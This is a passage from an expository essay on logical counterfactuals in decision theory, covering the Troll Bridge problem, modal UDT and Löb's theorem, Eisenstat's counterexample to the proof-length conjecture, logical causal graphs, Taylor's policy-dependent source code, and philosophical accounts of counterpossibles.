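4. PA now proves every amount for crossing, so the agent's first check, for a proof that crossing brings 10, succeeds. PA can verify this success, so it also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
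5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10. It also proves that not crossing brings 0, so the agent does not cross.

Demski goes directly from the two amounts in step 3 to the inconsistency of PA. Step 4 fills in the reasoning between them, which works only if crossing comes first in the search. A commenter called Stuart objected that the argument depends heavily on details of the agent's code, and the levels support this objection. If modal UDT tries not crossing first, it crosses only after failing to find a proof that not crossing brings 10. An inconsistent PA would have supplied that proof, so if the agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge is safe. PA proves this implication, so the agent crosses and gets 10.

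*Troll Bridge* treats a proof-based agent's decision not to cross as understandable, because such an agent can't know whether its logic is consistent. This explanation is too strong, since the agent that tries not crossing first does cross without a proof that PA is consistent. It only needs to prove that PA is consistent *if* it crosses.

Demski replied to Stuart that it would be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail. He added that one can change the troll to suit the agent, so that it blows up the bridge whenever that agent would cross for a dumb reason. Fallenstein's problem already contains a troll of this kind. Its penalty depends on whether PA refutes the action, and PA always does so at the first level where the agent takes it. Modal UDT in PA therefore fails on this problem with either search order.

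The original Troll Bridge is also easier because it is provably extensional. Its formulas contain □⊥, but no action variable appears inside a box. The optimality theorem therefore applies, and modal UDT in PA+1 crosses with either search order. If the troll instead blows up the bridge when PA+1 is inconsistent, the agent that tries crossing first fails again.

### An agent that could weigh the risk

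An agent that requires proof has some excuse for staying off the bridge, because it cannot take a calculated risk. Demski's *Troll Bridge* therefore gives a second version of the problem for an agent that assigns probabilities. This agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. It also has a chicken rule, which makes it take an action at once if it gives that action probability 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the possible payoffs), and stays off the bridge if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

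Suppose it is provable that crossing brings −10. The agent is then certain of this, so crossing has a lower expected utility than not crossing. Only the chicken rule could make the agent cross, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does bring −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing brings −10, and the agent doesn't cross.

The size of the penalty hardly matters. Even if the explosion lowered the agent's utility by only 0.000001, the agent would refuse to cross for a gain of 10, because it regards the explosion as certain if it crosses. Demski argued that the agent should be uncertain about its own consistency, give some probability to an explosion, and cross if the odds are good. The argument that the agent won't cross still works if it breaks ties in favor of crossing, provided the troll also blows up the bridge after a tie.

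A commenter objected that an agent with limited reasoning may not know everything that is provable, so a proof that crossing is bad might exist without affecting its expected utilities. Demski held that it is enough for the agent to respect the proofs it can see and to see this one eventually. A full argument for such an agent would have to be about the proofs it finds, which requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem like Critch's.

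Experience doesn't necessarily protect an agent either. Demski describes an agent based on a logical inductor that faces the bridge repeatedly and occasionally tries actions at random. The troll punishes random crossings too, since randomness counts as a dumb reason to cross. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this result.

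By contrast, an agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, crosses from the start and keeps getting 10 if its initial expectations are high enough. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski uses this contrast to set two conditions for a real Troll Bridge. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and yet it must seem that it could cross safely. A troll that punishes any agent that crosses without a record of earlier successful crossings would stop all learners, but it would fail the second condition because no learner could build up such a record.

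### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* doubted the proof. One parodied it by replacing "−10" with "1 = 2". If the agent crosses and PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2, then PA is inconsistent, so 1 = 2 is "true" within PA, and by Löb's theorem crossing implies 1 = 2. The parody fails at its second-last step, because PA cannot infer that 1 = 2 from the claim that some proof of 1 = 2 exists. That would amount to proving its own consistency. In the original argument, PA can infer the explosion because, under the problem's rules, the bridge explodes if PA is inconsistent.

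A valid proof would still leave open whether the agent reasons badly. One commenter thought the reasoning sounds sane in plain words: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. I have then proved I am consistent, which means I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up and I had better not cross.

Demski accepted this paraphrase but doubted that counterfactual reasoning should ever include the step "I'm obviously insane". He compared the agent to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the rest of the sequence. A move's consequences should determine whether it is foolish, but this player predicts the consequences by assuming that the move is foolish.

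The commenter replied that a weak player may reasonably distrust such moves, and that someone whose skill varies from day to day can learn from a few poor moves to be careful for the rest of the game. Demski conceded that this inference makes perfect sense, but he objected to a circular version in which the player's only reason to think the move foolish is that they expect to play badly afterwards. He allowed that the proof-based agent might be closer to the sensible chess player. He thought the probabilistic agent was plainly wrong, because it could cross as a calculated risk and has no prior reason to be certain of disaster.

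Another complaint is that the agent reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent. A defender answered that the agent has understood what kind of agent it is. On this view, the agent's code means that crossing would imply that PA is inconsistent, and an agent that looks for logical certainty isn't at fault when none is available. Demski agreed that it is not absurd in principle to think one could make PA inconsistent by doing what PA has proved one won't do. But he found it absurd for the agent to be sure of the explosion when, in some sense, its only reason is that it is sure. He also objected that this way of thinking leads to poor outcomes.

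The defender's claim about the code is correct for modal UDT with crossing first, because PA proves it. But it establishes only the conditional "if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent", and the dispute is over whether that conditional should guide a choice. Demski illustrates this by comparing the agent's reasoning with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. In the standard counterexample to that theory, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. On the usual account, an evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. The proof-based agent likewise refuses to cross because crossing would be bad news about PA.

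In the comment under *Troll Bridge* most relevant to third-person counterfactuals, a reader proposes that the agent's counterfactuals are right for somebody reasoning about it from outside, but wrong for the agent while it decides. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. Demski agreed with the comment.

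Under Fallenstein's definition, which is meant for outsiders, crossing leads to −10 for modal UDT with crossing first. This is a good answer for the observer in the comment, who has just seen the agent cross and wants to predict what happens next. But an observer judging a past choice knows that the agent stayed off the bridge and wants to know whether that was a mistake. For this observer, the answer depends on PA being inconsistent, which they don't believe. They have seen nothing that casts doubt on PA, and have no more reason to suppose it inconsistent than to change any other fact about the bridge.

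The same reasoning favours outcome 1 in Fallenstein's problem, although less directly. The penalty there depends on what PA proves about the agent's own action, so an observer who supposes a different action must also decide whether to suppose different proofs. If the proofs stay the same, PA doesn't refute action 1 and the agent gets outcome 1. If PA is still sound about the new action, the agent again gets outcome 1. Outcome 3 follows only if the observer supposes that the agent does something PA has proved it won't do.

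Another objection is that the troll may be unfair. A reader proposed that "a dumb reason" could mean taking an action that provably has a bad result, or following the chicken rule. An adapted Löbian proof then defeats almost any agent that crosses only when it expects crossing to be better, however it calculates its expectations. Losing to such a troll would therefore not count against any particular theory. Demski replied that this definition already assumes proofs are the right way to evaluate actions. He wanted each troll to target a specific theory and to punish only reasoning that the theory's own supporters would call bad.

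Under that standard, the problem exposes a conflict within proof-based decision theory. Its supporters need the chicken rule to keep out spurious proofs, but the rule also makes the new Löbian proof possible. Demski called this a catch-22. Dropping the rule would readmit the spurious proofs, which he considered much more common, unless something else excluded them. He also left open the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that we may have to accept agents with this weakness.

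Eisenstat drew a different lesson. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* reports that he presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that covers any theory separating counterfactuals from ordinary inference. In such a theory, an agent can prove that crossing implies an explosion and still expect a good result from crossing. The Löbian argument then fails at the step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent won't cross for a good reason". Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which has the same logical core, finds the fault at a similar step, where the proof reasons backwards from the agent's action to its cause.

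## Other ways to say what an untaken action would bring

A theory that separates counterfactuals from ordinary inference needs a rule for what changes along with an action and what stays fixed. Fallenstein's definition has no such rule. It uses whichever models of PA have the agent taking the action, so it gives no answer when there are none. Other proposals choose more directly which facts to change. Soares's agent that always picks Low is a good test for them, because anyone who reads its universe's code can see that Hi would yield 3, but Fallenstein's definition leaves this open.

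### Changing one fact in a graph

Causal decision theory has a well-known rule of this kind, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out. A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To find what an action would bring, one removes the arrows into the action's node, sets the node to that action, and follows the change along the outgoing arrows.

Soares and Fallenstein considered extending causal graphs to logical facts. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. An ordinary causal graph has separate nodes for the two actions, so changing one does not change the other. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so defecting looks better for every p. A *logical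 graph* adds a node for the output of the program that both players run, with an arrow to each action. Setting this node changes both actions at once, so the player compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

For the always-Low agent, setting the program's output to Hi gives a payoff of 3. This causes no contradiction, because the code no longer determines the output once the arrows into the node are cut.

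Nobody has a general method for drawing the graph. Such a method would have to recognize a copy of the agent's program even if the copy were written in another language or deliberately obscured. It would also have to represent looser connections. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then brings 1.6 on average and defecting 1.4, so the agent should cooperate, but the graph shows this only if it includes both the shared program and a source of randomness. Soares and Fallenstein also saw no clear way to decide how a change should spread to programs that correlate with the agent without ever mentioning it, such as a player that relies on a rough model of how the agent behaves.

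Even with the whole code in view, there may be several graphs to choose from. In the discussion under *A different angle on UDT*, Soares gave a universe that uses a second copy of the always-Low program to set the payoffs:

```
def A(): return Low      # the agent
def h(): return Hi
def m(): return Med
def l(): return Low      # the same code as A

def U():
    payoffs = {}
    payoffs[h()] = 3
    payoffs[m()] = 2
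    payoffs[l()] = 1
    return payoffs.get(A())
```

U fills in a table of payoffs and looks up the agent's action in it. A later entry replaces any earlier one with the same label. What would U return if the program "return Low" had returned Hi?

| Which copy returns Hi | Payoff table | Agent's action | U returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Hi 3, Med 2, Low 1 | Hi | 3 |
| l only | Hi 1, Med 2 | Low | no payoff |
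| both | Hi 1, Med 2 | Hi | 1 |

The usual rule for logical counterfactuals changes the program's output wherever the program runs, which gives the last row. Hi would then have brought 1, no more than Low did. Most people would probably say 3, because they treat l as part of the universe. Soares thought that a good logical graph should be able to give all three answers, depending on the question. He said the same of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where the right choice depends on whether you think you "could" change one player without the other. A graph can therefore make a counterfactual precise once somebody has said which copies change together, but the dispute was about which ones do.

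A commenter in the same discussion suggested basing the arrows on logical inference. Each sentence would be a node, and the premises of an inference would cause its conclusion. But if X and "X → Y" cause Y, then Y and "Y → X" cause X, so the arrows form cycles. Pearl's method assumes a graph without cycles, and the commenter could only suggest deleting some of the arrows.

According to *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, a single pair of sentences would be enough to rule out every graph without cycles. Each sentence would have to be clearly a counterfactual consequence of the other, yet supposing one would have to give a different world from supposing the other. No graph without cycles could represent this, because influence between two of its nodes can run only one way. The post leaves open whether such a pair exists.

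It is also unclear which things should have a settable node. Soares and Fallenstein asked how complex a program must be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. The graph method applies equally to both, since one can change the writing on the rock as easily as a program's output.

### Short proofs and long ones

Proof length might provide the missing order. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in May 2015, Garrabrant conjectured that ψ is a real counterfactual consequence of φ if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ.

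Newcomb's problem shows why this is attractive. Suppose a program decides to take one box after a very long calculation. The sensible conditional, "If it takes both boxes, the large box is empty", follows in a few steps from the code of the universe. Proving that the large box would be full requires a much longer proof, one that works through the whole calculation, establishes that the program doesn't take both boxes, and then uses the fact that a false assumption implies anything.

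Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "real consequence" without exact definitions. He also offered only a sufficient condition, so a real consequence might have no short proof. Most people at the workshop felt the conjecture had to be false, but they kept failing to find a counterexample and nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

This approach gives no answer for the always-Low agent. "If the agent takes Hi, it gets 3" has a short proof from the code of U. But the agent's code is a single line, so PA quickly refutes "the agent takes Hi", which gives a short proof of "if the agent takes Hi, it doesn't get 3" as well. For an agent that settled on Low only after a long calculation, the approach would give the answer 3.

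Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, which he presented in simplified form in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent:
            return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

The agent is a stripped-down modal UDT. Action 2 clearly brings 5, so the agent only has to check whether action 1 brings 10. PA is consistent, so one would expect action 1 to bring 10, but PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". The argument inside PA begins by supposing that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0.

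1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have brought 0.
2. The agent's code returns 1 only if its search succeeds. PA therefore proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves "A() = 1".
4. From these two theorems, PA proves "U() = 10". U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

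So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. PA does not prove the opposite conditional, "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0", because in models of PA that satisfy "PA is inconsistent", the search succeeds and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Under the conjecture, 0 is therefore the real consequence of action 1, since "A() = 1 → U() = 0" has a short proof and the opposite conditional has none. "PA is inconsistent" also counts as a real consequence of that action.

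Under Fallenstein's definition, action 1 also leads to 0, because the agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where it gets 0. Fallenstein pointed out that the problem in which no agent ever incurs the penalty is also a counterexample to the conjecture.

Eisenstat's example still works when both of the proofs being compared exist. Suppose the agent searches only proofs up to length n. PA can still prove that action 1 brings 0, and the length of that proof grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that action 1 brings 10, by tracing the agent's whole search, showing that the agent takes action 2, and deriving the result from the false assumption that it takes action 1. But any proof that action 1 brings 10 is longer than n, because the agent would find a shorter one, take action 1 and get 0, and PA would have proved something false.

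One could instead accept the answer 0 and conclude that our intuitions about impossible situations are unreliable. Eisenstat thought the proof counted against this, because step 2 reasons from the agent's action back to its cause, the successful search. Pearl's method blocks that inference by cutting the arrows into the action's node. The step is logically valid, but in his view it is not what we mean when we ask what action 1 would have led to. He added that nobody yet had a good equivalent of cutting arrows in logic.

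### A second attempt with proof length

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by starting from more of what we believe. An observer who thinks about Eisenstat's agent believes that PA is consistent. So the observer should add this to the axioms, along with the supposition that the agent takes action 1. The resulting axioms are inconsistent, and every sentence has both a proof and a disproof. The post therefore gives each sentence a value between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability of the counterfactual:

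value of φ = (length of the shortest disproof) / (length of the shortest proof + length of the shortest disproof)

The value is close to 1 when φ is much easier to prove than to refute. With the enlarged axioms, "U() = 10" follows from the code of U in a few steps. Its shortest disproof seems to require something like Gödel's second theorem, which takes many more steps. The value of "U() = 10" is therefore close to 1 and that of "U() = 0" is close to 0, which matches intuition. The revived conjecture is that the correct counterfactuals for modal agents are the ones with high values, if the consistency axioms are strong enough. The post explicitly presents this as a claim about third-person counterfactuals, because an agent that decided by these values could not be written in GL.

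The always-Low agent is a problem for this formula too. Suppose, with invented lengths, that the axioms together with "the agent takes Hi" yield a payoff of 3 in 20 steps but a contradiction in 15. Anything follows from a contradiction, so for every payoff the shortest proof and the shortest disproof are both about 15 steps long. Each payoff then gets a value of about 0.5, so 3 does not stand out. The post acknowledges this limitation and suggests that it may be reasonable. A mathematician can say a lot about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the refutation is long, but much less about what it would be like if something obvious were false. The post also mentions an exception, which is that before Bertrand Russell found his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from axioms of set theory that lead to a contradiction in a few lines. People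 who immediately say that Hi would have yielded 3 are doing something similar, and the formula doesn't capture it.

Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revived conjecture too. In the comments on *a new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, he said there was nothing deep about the counterexample, since it is easy to write statements that are difficult to evaluate. The basic weakness of proof length seems to be that a designer can make a sentence harder to settle without changing what depends on it. Eisenstat still saw some merit in the idea, noting an affinity between facts that are easy to establish, facts that depend on little while much depends on them, and events that come early in time. The revived conjecture was one attempt to make that affinity precise.

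### Probabilities instead of proofs

Evidential decision theory compares actions by conditional probabilities, and the standard formula for these is a ratio:

P(payoff is 3 | agent takes Hi) = P(payoff is 3 and agent takes Hi) / P(agent takes Hi)

For anyone who has read the code of the always-Low agent, this ratio is 0/0 and so gives no answer about Hi, whereas logic lets such an observer prove every answer. Assigning the ratio an arbitrary number would bring back the five-and-ten problem, because an agent certain of taking the five could value the ten at 0 and never discover the mistake.

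A little uncertainty about the action makes the ratio meaningful, but Soares and Fallenstein found this unsatisfactory. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the best action can look worse than the bad one. The probabilities are all well defined, but conditioning on an action also changes the beliefs about what caused it, which is the same backward step as in Eisenstat's proof.

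Forced exploration addresses this by having the agent take each action at random with some small probability. When the agent explores, a random number determines its action, so the action provides little evidence of damaged hardware or inconsistent axioms.

The method fails when something in the universe reacts to the exploration, as the troll does when it punishes random crossings. Predictors can cause similar trouble in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent sees whether the large box is full before choosing. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Suppose the agent follows a probabilistic chicken rule, which forces it to take any action whose probability falls too low. The predictor checks what the agent would do with a full box, keeps finding that the rule forces it to take both, and leaves the large box empty, so after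 a while the agent never sees it full.

An outside observer faces a more basic obstacle, because the agent being judged may not explore. One could study a modified program that returns Low 98 times in 100 and otherwise picks Hi or Med at random. It gets 3 when it picks Hi, as expected. But this is a different program, so the experiment answers the physical question. In a universe that rewards having exactly the always-Low code, the modified program would get nothing.

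Logical inductors offer uncertainty without random numbers. Their markets can give "A() = Hi" a probability well above 0 while A() still takes too long to compute. According to *Counterfactual Induction*, however, logical inductors learn too well for this purpose. If a series of similar sentences all turn out to be false, the inductor gives the next one a tiny probability long before a disproof appears. A trader then needs very little money to distort the probabilities conditional on that sentence, and the theory of logical induction has no good guarantees for them. The always-Low agent is an extreme case, because its one line of code leaves almost nothing to be uncertain about.

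One can also treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, as the philosopher Alan Hájek has long recommended. The probability of a payoff of 3 given Hi can then be 1 even if Hi has probability 0. *Counterfactual Induction* describes this as closer to how people think. To predict how a shock to the Estonian lumber supply would affect the price of pencils, people imagine the shock and work out what follows, rather than estimating the probability of both events and dividing by the probability of the shock.

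Something still has to determine the basic values, and the post uses proof length again. To evaluate φ in the impossible world where A holds, it starts from this ratio:

(shortest contradiction from A and φ together) / (shortest contradiction from A alone)

The ratio is low if φ clashes quickly with A. But if φ has nothing to do with the contradiction in A, both φ and ¬φ get a ratio of about 1, when the values of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. The post therefore adds further conditions, and the result is no longer an ordinary probability distribution. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and the statement "one of these happens" has a value of ½ for every choice of one, two or three of them. There are four ways to choose three events, so those four statements have a total value of 2. Under any probability distribution the total would be 3, so a trader could always profit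 from the difference. The post instead uses "valuations", in which the value of "φ or ψ" may be less than the sum of the values of φ and ψ, even if they exclude each other. It does not prove that all its conditions can be met at once.

This doesn't help with Hi either. Supposing that the always-Low program returns Hi already leads to a contradiction so quickly that adding "the payoff is 1" can hardly produce one any sooner than adding "the payoff is 3" does.

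Eisenstat suggested in the comments on *a new proposal for logical counterfactuals* that evidential decision theory could use a prior over logic, which assigns probabilities to logical statements before one has worked out which are true. An agent with such a prior hasn't yet ruled out its other actions. But someone must decide how much logic the prior already contains, and a prior that includes even a few steps of computation will have ruled out Hi.

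*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers a more permissive "subjective theory of counterfactuals". In a simple version, counterfactuals are beliefs in their own right, and logic requires only that the one about the action taken be true. That is enough to get an agent across the troll's bridge, but it barely constrains answers to third-person questions. The always-Low agent never takes Hi, so one observer may believe that Hi would have brought 3 and another that it would have brought 1, without either breaking a rule.

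### Doing without impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor proposed giving up logical counterfactuals. She considers a robot that reads its own source code, takes action X, and later simulates the code and finds that it returns X. When it acted, the robot felt that it could have taken Y. To evaluate that option with a logical counterfactual, it would have to imagine a world where the same code returns Y, which is incoherent. Taylor described two ways to avoid this problem.

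One alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. There are only the agent's actions, its observations, and its uncertainty while it is still deciding. While deciding, it can use material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get 10", because it doesn't yet know that the "if" part is false. Proof-based agents already work like this. Once the agent has acted and knows its code, all its conditionals about other actions are trivially true and no longer useful.

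Taylor recognized that this makes it hard to judge somebody else's choice. Whether a conditional is informative depends on what the person using it knows. Someone who has read only the universe's code can say that the always-Low agent would get 3 if it chose Hi. Someone who has also read the agent's code knows more but cannot say this. Neither person is mistaken, and there is no neutral position for deciding between them.

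Fallenstein's definition can be seen as choosing one state of knowledge for everyone: what PA proves. That would give observers a common standard, but Eisenstat's example makes it less attractive. Since PA can't settle whether it is consistent, one would expect it to leave open what action 1 would bring. Instead, PA proves that action 1 brings 0, through an unexpected connection between the agent's choice and the consistency of arithmetic.

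Material conditionals also go wrong when an agent chooses a policy before it knows what it will observe. Suppose an agent has an even chance of receiving some money and, if it does, a 1 in 100 chance of dancing. It considers the policy "if I receive the money, I dance". This conditional is true whenever the money doesn't arrive, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505. Given that the conditional is true, the probability of receiving the money is 0.005/0.505, or about 1 per cent. Considering the policy therefore makes the agent almost certain that it won't be paid. Taylor's answer was for the agent to consider dancing only after it has seen the money. This avoids the problem, but gives up the feature that updateless decision theory is named for.

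Her other proposal, which she had come to prefer, is *policy-dependent source code*. The same code cannot produce two policies, so if the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, and it would have seen that code when it looked. This imagined world is coherent, and a proof that "this code returns X" doesn't contradict it, because the robot would not have had this code. Taylor therefore thinks such an agent doesn't need a chicken rule.

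The always-Low agent becomes easy to judge. If it had taken Hi, it would have been another program, perhaps "return Hi", and received 3. This resembles the physical counterfactual, in which somebody swaps the agent, but the supposition also reaches into the past. If the code was different, the programmers wrote something different, and something must have led them to do so. In Soares's universe with two copies, the code alone doesn't determine whether the second copy also changes, but the history of how the two were written might. The answer is 1 if someone copied one from the other, because both change, and 3 if two people happened to write the same line.

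Reaching into the past has a drawback. Critics of the proposal asked about an agent that has learned over a lifetime that turning left yields 10. To evaluate turning right, it must imagine a world in which its programming makes it turn right despite this experience. Such a world may differ from ours in many other ways. Suppose that for each N there is a possible agent with a built-in exception that makes it turn right whenever it has done so on fewer than 1 in N occasions. If about a tenth of these agents live in extremely rewarding worlds, then one with N of around 10 probably does. Whenever the real agent has turned right on fewer than a tenth of its turns, turning right again starts to look like evidence that it lives in that rewarding world. It may therefore never learn to turn left more than 90 per cent of the time.

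Taylor replied that the logical counterfactual is even stranger, because it supposes that a program that always picks the best option picks the right-hand one even though the left-hand one is best. She found it easier to believe that the program was never a perfect maximizer. She also compared her proposal to evidential decision theory in the smoking problem, because both treat the kind of agent one is as depending on one's choice. She did not claim to have a finished theory, but argued that her proposal at least avoids the contradiction that stands in the way of any complete theory of logical counterfactuals.

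### What philosophers say about counterpossibles

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard philosophical account of ordinary counterfactuals around 1970. On this account, "If it had rained, the match would have been off" is true if the match is off in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where it rains. A counterpossible has an "if" part that holds in no possible world, so every counterpossible is trivially true because no world could make it false. "If the always-Low program had returned Hi, it would have received 3" is true, but so is the same sentence with 1 in place of 3. An observer comparing actions is therefore no better off than with material conditionals.

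Timothy Williamson has defended this result, partly by arguing that the apparent differences between counterpossibles disappear when we reason carefully. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after enough steps 0 would be 1, so someone who had given no right answers would have given one. The argument is even shorter for the always-Low program. If "return Low" returned Hi, then Hi and Low would be the same action, so 3 and 1 would be the same payoff.

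Other philosophers think some counterpossibles are plainly false. Thomas Hobbes wrongly believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. Daniel Nolan's example is that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared. That seems true, and the claim that they would have cared seems false. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computing. Most researchers believe P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. If P were equal to NP, much of the cryptography on the internet would fail, and this claim would still seem right after somebody had proved that P ≠ NP.

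To make room for such differences, these philosophers add *impossible worlds*, where contradictions may hold and the consequences of a truth need not all be true. Williamson's chain of steps then fails, because a world where 5 + 7 is 13 need not be one where 5 + 6 is 12. There is also a world where the always-Low program returns Hi, the universe otherwise works as written, and the payoff is 3. But there are other worlds where the program returns Hi and the payoff is 1. The payoff that Hi would bring depends on which of these worlds counts as most similar to ours, and people's judgments about counterpossibles are often unclear and easily swayed even when they know all the relevant facts. In Eisenstat's example, the choice is between a world where the agent takes action 1 without having found a proof and one where it found a proof because PA is inconsistent. Most people would judge the first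 to be closer to ours, but nothing in the account explains why.

The pair of sentences described in *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* would also be a problem here. Suppose the most similar world where φ holds also contains ψ, and the most similar world where ψ holds also contains φ. Each world is then at least as similar to ours as the other, so if there are no ties, they are the same world. If two sentences counterfactually implied each other but described different worlds, no single ranking of worlds could be right.

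Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* uses models of PA, which are much easier to work with than the philosophers' impossible worlds. It doesn't have to rank the models by similarity, because its definition requires an action to have the same outcome in every model where the agent takes it. But no model of PA can contain anything that PA refutes, such as the always-Low agent taking Hi.
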